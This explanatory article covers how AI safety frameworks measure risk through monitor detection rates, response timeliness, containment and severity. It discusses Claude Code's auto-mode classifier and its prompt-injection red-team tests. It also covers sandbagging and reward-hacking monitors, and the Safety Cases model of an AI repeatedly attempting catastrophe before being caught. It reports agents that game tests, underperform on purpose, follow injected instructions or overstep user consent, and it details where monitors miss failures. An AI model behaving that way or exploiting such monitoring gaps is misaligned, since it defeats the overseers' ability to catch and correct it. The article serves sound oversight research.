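# Measuring Detection, Response Delay and Severity in AI Safety Frameworks

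## How failure, detection, response and harm fit together

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety framework is a set of written rules that a developer or regulator uses to tie measured risk to required safeguards and decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. These frameworks deal mainly with the most severe outcomes, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out large cyberattacks or escapes human control.

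How much protection a framework gives depends on how often someone notices when a system misbehaves, how quickly they act, and how bad the damage is when they fail to notice or act in time. All of this is hard to observe. Unnoticed failures are never logged, so developers cannot work out from the log alone what share of failures they missed. The worst outcomes have mostly not happened yet, so there is no record of them to count. Developers therefore use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the ones they cannot observe directly.

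### Two current frameworks and what they measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research itself). Each area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise that risk. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document for its legal duties in California and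 the European Union.

OpenAI describes its automated evaluations as measures of proxies, which approximate whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it sets in advance the score that will count as a warning. It checks the automated results with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting and tools may draw out more later.

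Decisions under the framework depend on this kind of evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that internal evaluations and expert assessments had led it to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company still called the evidence preliminary. It said that this evidence and a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had together added urgency to its work on safeguards.

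Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, instead pairs four thresholds with the mitigations Anthropic thinks they require. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one concerns AI that automates research and development. The company separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies do not. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the risk that remains after its mitigations.

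Outsiders most want to know the size of that leftover risk, but Anthropic cannot measure it directly. The company concedes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, when version 2.2 of the policy was still in force, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

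Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, read the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measurement model, the social science term for a model that connects something unobservable with things one can observe. The unobservable variable was catastrophic risk. The indicators were a model's capabilities, its scores on particular tasks, the results of adversarial testing and the setting of its deployment, and the output was a safety level. Such a measurement model needs validity (the level reflects the actual risk) and reliability (different assessors reach the same level). Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy, but it still infers a risk it cannot observe from indicators it can.

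Safety standards in other industries express risk as some combination of the severity and likelihood of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, however, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A capability score concerns what a model could do, and gives little information about how often a deployed system fails or how many of its failures somebody stops. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numerical scores can mislead when used badly, particularly to compare risks across domains or to allocate resources, because they compress uncertainty and create false precision. Risks such as loss of control pose a separate difficulty because the relevant historical data are missing.

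### Failure and harm

A *failure* is a defined unwanted behaviour of an AI system, whether or not it hurts anyone. A *harm* is damage to people, property or institutions that occurs despite the safeguards, and it may or may not be caused by a failure. People discussing AI incidents often conflate the two, and then treat a proxy for one as a proxy for the other.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, preprint, November 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. (R-BED stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, a proposed procedure for connecting test evidence to deployment decisions.) In the made-up test, the agent reads 20 notes from untrusted sources, each containing an instruction to refund more than the rules allow, and 3 of them lead it to attempt an oversized refund. The company then adds a check on its own server, outside the model's control. Such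 notes still lead to attempts, so the failure persists, but none of 60 forced attempts results in a payment. Testing only the model would have shown no improvement, and looking only at completed refunds would have missed that the agent was still following instructions from untrusted sources.

Harm can also arise with no failure at all. If the refund policy is unfair, an agent that applies it perfectly will treat customers unfairly, and no failure detector will raise an alarm. Srivastava calls this harm from intended behaviour. Misuse is a separate route to harm, in which a person or another agent uses the system for a purpose its makers did not intend. The expected loss from misuse is the probability of an attempt, multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds against the controls and by the severity of a success. The probability of an attempt changes over time because attackers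 respond to the system and its defences. OpenAI similarly plans separate safeguards against a malicious user and against a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own.

The borders between routes are partly a matter of definition. When a user tricks a model into giving forbidden help, an evaluator could classify the event as misuse or as a model failure. Either is defensible, as long as the evaluator does not count the same loss twice. When the overlap between routes is unknown, Srivastava treats the sum of their expected losses as the safe upper bound.

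### The loss identity, step by step

The notation here describes one task, one defined kind of failure and one defined kind of harm. F is the event that the failure occurs, H is the event that harm results, and S is the severity of the harm on a numerical scale such as dollars, deaths or hours of outage. P is a probability, and E is an expected value, the average over many tasks. A vertical bar means "given".

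Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derived the formula in February 2026. They begin by splitting the average loss into tasks with harm and tasks without it, each weighted by how often it occurs:

E[loss] = E[loss | H] × P(H) + E[loss | no H] × P(no H)

Without harm there is no loss, so the last term is zero. What remains is the average severity of a harm times the probability of harm. That probability splits in the same way:

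P(H) = P(H | F) × P(F) + P(H | no F) × P(no F)

Srivastava and Sah assume that harm requires a failure, which removes the second term here as well. Substituting gives the identity:

**E[loss] = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H]**

The three factors correspond to different kinds of work. Better models lower P(F). Better controls and oversight lower P(H | F), the probability that a failure turns into harm. E[S | H] depends on what is at stake. Srivastava and Sah make P(H | F) depend on the level of automation, assume that automation does not affect P(F), and derive how loss changes with automation.

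Srivastava and Sah question that last assumption themselves in their account of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012. Knight had deployed software with a configuration error that reactivated dormant code, and its orders went out with little real-time monitoring. Srivastava and Sah suggest that so much automation may also have discouraged testing before launch, in which case it raised P(F) as well. The case illustrates how failures can happen faster than people can respond, but their arithmetic for it is weaker. They set the $440 million equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, where $500 million is their estimate of the firm's maximum exposure, and conclude that the probability of failure was about 0.98. But the left side of the identity is an average loss over many deployments, and they used the loss from a single one. Their calculation would give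 the same 0.98 even if the accident happened only once in a thousand deployments.

In R-BED, Srivastava keeps the three factors but changes what they depend on. Every factor now refers to a particular configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and controls, so two deployments of the same model may have different failure rates. Severity depends on both the failure and the harm. Srivastava uses separate sums for intended behaviour and misuse, so he need not assume that all harm comes from failure. The equation is true by definition for any system, as long as the terms exist, but it predicts nothing without evidence for each factor, and Srivastava says explicitly that it is not a validated forecasting model. He also restricts it to harms with a real numerical scale, so rating damage to reputation or dignity 3 out of 5 is not enough to include it.

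### Detection, timely response and containment

Monitoring can lower P(H | F), the probability of harm given a failure, but a single value for it doesn't separate detecting a failure from preventing the harm. Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender whose reviewers catch 85 per cent of failures in automated credit decisions, and they set P(H | F) at 0.15. This assumes that catching a failure always prevents the harm. That is reasonable when a reviewer must approve each loan before any money moves, but it would be badly wrong for a monitor that reads the previous day's transactions, because the harm may already have happened.

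Srivastava's later preprint therefore divides the work of a monitoring policy into three steps:

- **d**, the detection probability, is the share of failures that someone or something notices, among all failures that occur.
- **t**, the timely response probability, is the share of detected failures on which a person or an automatic control acts before harm begins.
- **c**, the containment probability, is the share of timely responses that stop the harm.

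The share of all failures that pass through every step is *d* × *t* × *c*. Each share is measured only among failures that passed the previous step, so the shares can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent.

OpenAI's framework describes the same chain in words. One of its possible arguments for the safety of a powerful model is that monitors will catch malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, through detection and enforcement "within an acceptable time frame". The argument requires d, t and c all to be high, but as stated it includes no number for any of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise treats detection and triage separately from investigation, mitigation and response.

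To get from *dtc* to harm, call the probability that a failure causes harm when there is no monitoring *h*. Under monitoring, every failure is either contained or uncontained:

P(H | F) = P(H | F, contained) × dtc + P(H | F, uncontained) × (1 − dtc)

Suppose that contained failures never cause harm, and that uncontained failures cause harm exactly as often as failures did before. The first term is then zero, the second is *h* × (1 − dtc), and the expected loss becomes:

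**E[loss] = P(F) × h × (1 − dtc) × E[S | H, F]**

This is the containment formula. Unlike the loss identity, it is a model, and it can be false. Srivastava states five assumptions on which it depends:

- **A1.** The monitoring policy changes neither how often failures occur nor how severe a harm is once it happens.
- **A2.** Contained failures do no harm.
- **A3.** Failures that escape detection or containment are as dangerous as the average failure.
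- **A4.** Every term comes from the same kinds of failure under the same operating conditions, and the baseline *h* includes no detection or containment of its own.
- **A5.** Containment comes before harm.

Anyone can check the algebra by hand, but nobody yet knows whether it describes real deployments. R-BED was specified by a single independent researcher, Srivastava, who states that no part of it has been empirically validated. He lists seven hypotheses for others to test. Nobody has yet tested the one that bears directly on the formula, which is that estimates of how well a control works, taken from tests with and without it, will predict the containment later observed in operation.

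### A worked example

Suppose an AI system fails on 1 task in 1,000, one in five failures causes harm without monitoring, and the average harm costs $50,000. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.2 × $50,000, or $10 per task.

We now add a monitoring policy with d = 0.9, t = 0.6 and c = 0.8. Over a million tasks, the system produces 1,000 failures. The monitor detects 900 of them. Someone acts in time on 540, and 432 of those responses succeed. That leaves 568 uncontained failures, of which a fifth, about 114, cause harm. The expected loss falls to $5.68 a task.

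| Policy | d | t | c | Baseline harm remaining | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | none | none | none | 100% | $10.00 |
| Initial policy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 56.8% | $5.68 |
| Better detection | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 52.5% | $5.25 |
| Faster response | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 35.2% | $3.52 |

Raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 is a large technical achievement, since the monitor then misses a tenth as many failures, but it saves only 43 cents a task. Raising t from 0.6 to 0.9 saves more, $2.16, because under the initial policy 100 failures go undetected while 360 are detected but handled too late. Even a perfect detector would leave the loss at $5.20. If t is zero, detection prevents no loss at any rate. A developer who publishes only a detection rate has therefore left out most of what a reader needs.

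### What happens to the numbers when an assumption fails

A3 is probably the easiest of the five to break without noticing, because a detection rate counts failures regardless of how dangerous they are. Suppose 200 of the same 1,000 failures would certainly cause harm and the other 800 never would. A monitor that catches all 800 harmless failures and only 100 of the dangerous ones has a detection rate of 0.9. With t and c unchanged, people contain 48 of the dangerous failures and the other 152 cause harm, for a loss of $7.60 a task. A monitor that catches all 200 dangerous failures and 700 harmless ones has the same detection rate but a loss of $5.20. The formula gives $5.68 in both cases. As Srivastava notes, it overestimates the loss when detection favours the harmful failures and underestimates it when detection favours the harmless ones.

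A1 can fail through a change in either frequency or severity. If people trust the monitored system with riskier work and the failure rate rises from 1 to about 1.76 per 1,000 tasks, the expected loss returns to $10. Severity can also change, even when a control works well. In one of Srivastava's invented comparisons, a server-side limit cuts the probability that a failure causes harm from 0.80 to 0.01, but average severity rises from 60 to 70 currency units because the few harms that still get through are the larger ones. The control is clearly worth having, since expected loss falls from 1.92 units to 0.028, but using the old severity figure would underestimate the remaining loss.

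The usual danger with A4 is double counting. Suppose the figure of one harm in five came from records of a system that already had this monitor running. The true loss with the monitor is then $10 a task, and multiplying by 0.568 counts the monitor's effect twice.

Knight Capital is a useful test for A2 and A5. The firm's losses built up over 45 minutes, and operators eventually halted the system. Under the definitions above, that response was not timely because the harm had begun long before. Yet a halt after five minutes would presumably have saved a great deal of money. The formula does not capture this because it treats harm as either happening or not. Where damage accumulates, a faster response mainly reduces severity, which A1 holds fixed. An analyst can correct for this by estimating severity separately for each response time, but this requires much more data.

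Even when all five assumptions hold, the inputs are seldom single numbers. Srivastava gives a hypothetical case of 100,000 sessions in which every term is a range, for instance d between 0.7 and 0.9 and t and c each between 0.6 and 0.8. The loss that monitoring avoids then lies between 252 and 6,912 currency units, so the upper figure is 27 times the lower one. Calculating separate bounds for the loss with monitoring and the loss without it, and then subtracting, would give a range from −7,976 to 11,576, which doesn't show whether monitoring helps at all. This range is misleadingly wide because it pairs a high failure rate in one scenario with a low failure rate in the other, although both scenarios concern the same system.

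## Detection probability measured with planted failures

We cannot calculate the detection probability *d* from a monitor's log, because the log does not include the total number of failures. OpenAI, for instance, ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, according to SecurityBrief, a trade publication. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and the monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported. That last result is reassuring, but the figures exclude any failures that both the monitor and employees missed, so they do not give a value for *d*.

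Testers can measure how often a monitor detects failures by planting known ones. If they insert 200 and the monitor flags 170, its detection rate on those failures is 85 per cent. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, began using language models to check whether AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) had cheated on its evaluations. It had no transcripts with known answers to check these monitors against, so it built *MALT* (2025), a collection of transcripts reviewed by hand. The collection includes runs in which agents misbehaved unprompted, runs in which METR told them to misbehave, and runs confirmed as harmless.

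METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) plants failures by giving an agent a secret side task alongside an ordinary software task. A monitor reads the transcript and the main task's instructions, but not the side task's, and gives the run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. METR sets the alert threshold so that 5 per cent of innocent runs trigger it. The evaluation had only six main tasks, so it is more useful as an example of the design than as a source of detection rates.

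### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision

Three shares describe a monitor's performance, and each has a different denominator:

- The **detection rate** is the share of failures that the monitor flags. Papers also call it recall or the true positive rate. The miss rate is one minus this number.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that turn out to be real failures.

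A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), which tests whether monitors can identify the agent decisions that a user ought to hear about, reports both rates because a monitor can also reduce its false alarms by missing more of those decisions.

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, depends on how common failures are. Suppose an AI system completes a million runs, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the bad runs and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the rest. It produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so precision is below 1 per cent and a reviewer has to read about 112 alerts to find each failure. Catching every bad run would barely raise precision, since it would add only ten true alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1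 per cent would raise it to about 8 per cent.

Test samples often hide this. For each benchmark, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* used 50 cases that warranted disclosure and 50 that did not. On a sample split evenly like this, the monitor in the example would have a precision of 99 per cent. The two error rates can carry over from such a sample to deployment if the cases are similar, but precision cannot.

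A monitor can also look better than it is when most runs in the sample are failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replayed the actions of coding agents through a rule-based monitor designed to predict which runs would fail at their task. On one dataset, the monitor caught 95.5 per cent of failures with a precision of 85.9 per cent. But its lift, the ratio of its precision to that of flagging runs at random, was only 1.02, which implies that about 84 per cent of the runs were failures. At a stricter setting that produced no false alarms, the monitor caught 11.3 per cent of failures.

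The measured false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless runs are used. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects an error in how its earlier version measured false alarms from a detector of tampering with an agent's stored memory. The earlier version used sessions in which a defence had held against an attack, rather than ordinary use. A follow-up with 13 models and 4,160 sessions of routine email work found false-alarm rates of 24.7 per cent when agents could choose whether to consult their memory and 57.6 per cent when they had to. The detector was reacting to the routine step of looking something up before sending a message.

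An agent that honestly tries and fails can also be hard to tell from one that is reward hacking, or gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task, because the two can leave very similar transcripts. A monitor that merely reacts to poor results would look accurate if every harmless run in the sample were a success. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. Its pass mark, fixed before the tests, allows alerts on at most 20 per cent of honest failures.

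### What a clean test record can prove

Testers sometimes see no failures at all. The true rate may still be above zero, and the number of trials determines how far above. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance drops to one minus the chosen confidence:

**upper bound = 1 − (1 − confidence)^(1/*n*)**

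At 95 per cent confidence, 29 clean trials are enough to show that the rate is below 0.10. Showing that it is below 0.01 takes 299, and showing that it is below 0.001 takes 2,995. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor's misses. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of failures, a developer must plant 299 failures and the monitor must catch them all. If it misses one, the requirement rises to 473. Srivastava asks evaluators to fix the acceptable rate before the test, so that nobody can choose a threshold to suit the result.

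The formula assumes independent trials drawn from the conditions of real use, and repeated tests easily break that assumption. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides an example. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, auto mode replaces the user's approval of individual commands with a classifier that can block them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to attack the agent with malicious instructions hidden in material it read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode.

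Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4 per cent. If repeats of the same scenario tend to have the same result, the evidence is closer to 72 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 4 per cent. The test is also weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because few attacks would have succeeded without it. With approvals switched off and no added safeguards, an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

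### Measured rates for monitors and human reviewers

Tests in which the dangerous action does reach the monitor give more informative figures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the classifier's error rates on real and synthetic actions, and the company's August 2026 announcement compares the classifier with human reviewers. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a preprint about reward hacking, tests several monitors on two groups of AI models. The figures below are for one of those monitors, Claude Haiku 4.5.

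| Source | Monitor | Failures tested | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifier | 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 83% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Anthropic | Classifier | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94.3% | as above |
| Anthropic | Classifier | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 89% | none reported |
| Anthropic | Human reviewers | the same 1,053 commands | 13.6% | none reported |
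| *It's Just a Small Weapon* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 232 reward hacks by gpt-oss-20b | 86% | set at 2% |
| *It's Just a Small Weapon* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 294 reward hacks by character-trained models | 61% | set at 2% |

The classifier in Claude Code works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, checks each action that the product does not already allow. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of the real overreaching actions and 1.8 per cent of the synthetic leaks, but it also blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent, but misses rose to 17 per cent of the real cases and 5.7 per cent of the synthetic ones. Anthropic accepted the extra misses for the sake of convenience, and published the error rates with and without the second stage.

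With a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per action, a session with 200 checked actions would have about a 55 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if alarms were independent. Anthropic keeps this tolerable by limiting how much each block disrupts the work. The agent receives the reason and usually tries another route, and a person steps in only after repeated blocks.

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built coding environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They rejected 143 of the commands. Their detection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed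 level.

Srivastava would require this kind of test, with seeded errors and a realistic workload, before crediting human oversight at all. The result supports the view that people asked to approve everything soon stop reading. Ordinary users approve 97 per cent of such requests but reject 39 per cent of the broader plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention when decisions are fewer and larger. However, the 13.6 per cent figure should not be generalised to all human review, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and Anthropic published the comparison while making the classifier the default. There is also no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier, so it is unclear how much of the classifier's lead comes from blocking more actions overall.

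*It's Just a Small Weapon* shows how much a detection rate depends on which model's failures testers use. One of its benchmarks, Impossible-LiveCodeBench, consists of coding tasks that an honest solution cannot pass. On those tasks, with the same threshold throughout and the agents' reasoning hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86 per cent of the hacks by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 61 per cent of those by models trained to have a particular character. The threshold was set for a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, but that rate is uncertain because it is based on only 187 honest runs, and 2 per cent of those is fewer than four.

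### Why two miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Developers often add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. If one misses 10 per cent of failures, the other misses 20 per cent, and their misses are independent, then 2 per cent of failures (10 per cent of 20 per cent) escape both. If the two monitors share training data or perform poorly on the same ambiguous cases, their misses coincide and more than 2 per cent escape both.

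When nobody has shown independence, the Fréchet bounds give the full range of possibilities. For miss rates *a* and *b*:

**max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(*a*, *b*)**

If one monitor misses 10 per cent of failures and a second misses 20 per cent, both may miss between 0 and 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the second monitor catches nothing that the first missed, and the true joint miss rate is five times the 2 per cent found by multiplying the two rates.

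The August study contains enough data to check a real pair, a classifier and human testers. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed. Both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4 per cent. Independence would predict 9.5 per cent, and the Fréchet ceiling is 11.0 per cent, the classifier's own miss rate. These rates are close together because the testers caught so few commands overall. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers caught 6, whereas independence would predict about 16, so these commands were apparently harder for people too. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

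### From one attempt to a whole deployment

A detection rate describes a single failure, but a safety framework has to cover months of use. The obvious way to calculate the risk from an AI system that deliberately tries to cause a catastrophe is to assume that each of *n* attempts has the same chance *p* of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 87 per cent when *p* is 2 per cent and *n* is 100.

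Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, reject this model because developers would not allow 100 attempts without responding. The risk of catastrophe depends on the response policy, meaning what the developer does after catching an attempt. They consider an extreme policy, "one and done", in which the developer withdraws all its AI systems after catching one clear and competent attempt. It keeps them withdrawn until it has a newly approved safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. Under this policy, a catastrophe requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches any.

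Let *s* be the probability that an attempt succeeds unseen and *q* the probability that someone catches it. Otherwise the attempt fizzles out unnoticed, with probability 1 − *s* − *q*, and the system can try again. The chance of success before the first catch is the sum over the first attempt, the second attempt after one fizzle, and so on:

*s* + (1 − *s* − *q*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *q*)²*s* + … = ***s* / (*s* + *q*)**

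If *s* is 2 per cent and *q* is 18 per cent, the result is 10 per cent, however many attempts the system might have made. The result depends only on the ratio of *s* to *q*, so halving both would slow the process but leave the final risk the same. Clymer and colleagues multiply the result by the probability that the system makes any competent attempt. To estimate *s* and *q*, they propose building test environments in which a model pursues the best strategy available to it, and recording how often it succeeds and how often someone catches it.

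The formula treats attempts as independent, but Clymer and colleagues explain that a system that fails without being noticed may learn about the defences and do better next time. To account for this, they suggest giving the model practice attempts before measuring *s*. Attempts may also happen at once, leaving no time to react after the first is caught. Fifty simultaneous attempts, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, would give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.

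The policy may also fail. Suppose a catch leads to a shutdown only half the time, perhaps because the alert is one of 10,089 and a tired reviewer dismisses it. The risk becomes *s* / (*s* + *q*/2), or 18 per cent in the example. Because *q* should count only the catches that people recognise and act on, the false-alarm rate affects catastrophic risk even though it isn't in the formula.

### Detecting a dangerous capability

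Frameworks also have to detect the moment at which a model's capability passes a threshold. If the tests miss it, the safeguards attached to the threshold never come into force. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this problem mathematically. They place danger on a single scale and give each level *u* a test sensitivity *r*(*u*), which describes how readily the available tests reveal a capability at that level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has revealed. If the model's true level is *y*, the probability that the estimate is no higher than *x* is:

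**F(*x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y***

The more sensitive testing there is between *x* and the true level, the more likely the evaluator is to see something above *x*. Detection can fail because the estimate is biased, staying well below the true level, or because it lags, passing the threshold long after the model did. When sensitivity has the same value *k* everywhere, the average underestimate settles at about 1/*k*.

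Bova and colleagues work through invented cases on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. Their weaker set of tests has a chance of just under 0.1 of missing the crossing. When it does detect the crossing, it is 1.5 steps late on average, compared with half a step for a set four times as sensitive. They then suppose that evaluators lack good tests above level 6, so sensitivity there falls to 0.1. The weaker set's chance of missing the crossing rises to 0.4. A sensitivity of 0.5 reproduces both probabilities: exp(−0.5 × 5) is 0.08, and exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) is 0.41. The stronger set's chance of a miss is only about 0.1, because one unit of good testing just beyond the threshold is usually enough to detect the crossing. If the threshold itself lies in the range where sensitivity has fallen, the chance of a miss rises above 0.8 for both sets.

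If evaluators instead concentrate their tests at the top of the scale, they have little idea how fast danger is rising until it has passed the threshold, and may have no response ready. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a testing budget between the current frontier and more severe capabilities. They expect competition to discourage this. Companies may fund tests well at first and then cut back, so the estimates look accurate for years before models outgrow the tests. When a release date is near, evaluators may also dismiss a correct early warning as a false alarm.

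The model helps explain how testing can fail, but it cannot yet be used to estimate how likely a real developer is to miss a threshold. It assumes there are no false positives and treats all danger as varying along one dimension. Bova and colleagues also found it hard to infer sensitivities from published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, a testing organisation.

In principle, evaluators could measure sensitivity by planting failures here too, using models known to be hiding a capability. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports several attempts to detect it. A tool that scans transcripts detected 84 per cent of cases where researchers had told a model to sandbag. Researchers also used such prompted cases to train a method that detects sandbagging from a model's internal activity. It worked on a model that underperformed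 broadly but failed on one that underperformed selectively.

### Do planted failures resemble real ones?

That result matters for assumption A4, which requires every term in the containment formula to come from the same kinds of failure in the same conditions. A detection rate from planted failures satisfies A4 only if a monitor finds them about as easily as real ones.

Much of the case for planting failures is that real ones are hard to collect. Severe failures are rare, and someone has to notice one before it can enter a test set. The 52 real actions in Anthropic's test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test could not include failures that everyone had overlooked. OpenAI faced the same limit in July 2026, when it replayed a small set of past incidents with a new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more misaligned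 actions than before, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity, but replay can only test a monitor on incidents the company already knows about. Testers can plant failures without anyone having noticed a real one, and can make them harder to detect than any they expect in practice.

Developers can also use planted failures to improve a monitor. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen its classifier. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The gain on unseen attacks is good evidence of a real improvement. Anthropic warns readers not to treat 7 per cent as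 the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Testing with harsher attacks does not always give a cautious estimate of the detection rate, because a more malicious action is not necessarily harder to detect. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7 per cent of synthetic examples of data leaks and 17 per cent of real actions in which an agent overreached. With only 52 real cases, the plausible range for the second figure is 9 to 30 per cent, but even the low end is above the synthetic set's range of roughly 4 to 7 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the subject matter, since one set covers data leaks and the other covers many kinds of overreach. Ambiguity about what the user has agreed to may also contribute. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that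 the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" some work without meaning that it may overwrite the project's history. This kind of ambiguity develops over a long exchange between a person and an agent, and is absent when the test is a planted command that is clearly dangerous.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of an outside experiment with 253 actions, which was designed to make authorised and unauthorised targets hard to tell apart. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8 per cent of the legitimate ones. Like Apollo's attacks, these cases are not typical of ordinary use, but they also show how much a detection rate can change when testers choose different failures.

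Some researchers prefer to study natural behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies automated judges to 8,600 real transcripts, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This avoids the artificiality of planted failures, but the judges miss some failures and the transcripts do not show how many. Testers can compare the two kinds of failure using collections that contain both natural and prompted examples, such as METR's. If a monitor's detection rate is similar on both, testers have some reason to trust planted failures, which are easier to produce.

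Until a developer has made that check, planted failures are better for comparing monitors than for estimating *d*. An error in *d* matters little where responses are usually late. It matters more for a classifier that blocks actions before they run, because detecting a failure also contains it, so the remaining harm is proportional to the miss rate. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, 57 would get through at Anthropic's miss rate for synthetic actions and 170 at its rate for real ones.

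## Detection inferred from recorded incidents

Records of past incidents contain real failures rather than planted ones. Like a monitor's log, they omit failures that nobody noticed, and they also omit those that people noticed but never made public. Such records can show that a kind of failure happens and give a minimum for how often it does. To learn more from them, a reader has to know how incidents come to be included.

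### How the databases collect cases

Human editors run the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that in 2024 held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports about them (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). Several reports on the same event count as one incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions to ask about each case: was there a specific event, can they identify an AI system, did that system help to cause the event, was there harm or a credible near harm, and is the evidence adequate? Editors prefer official documents such as court filings, then independent journalism, and accept a social media post when it is the only direct evidence. Many of the earliest cases came from a research assistant who searched Google and read promising links on the first three pages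 of results. The database therefore describes its contents as representative of "public incidents", which may differ a great deal from the incidents known inside the industry.

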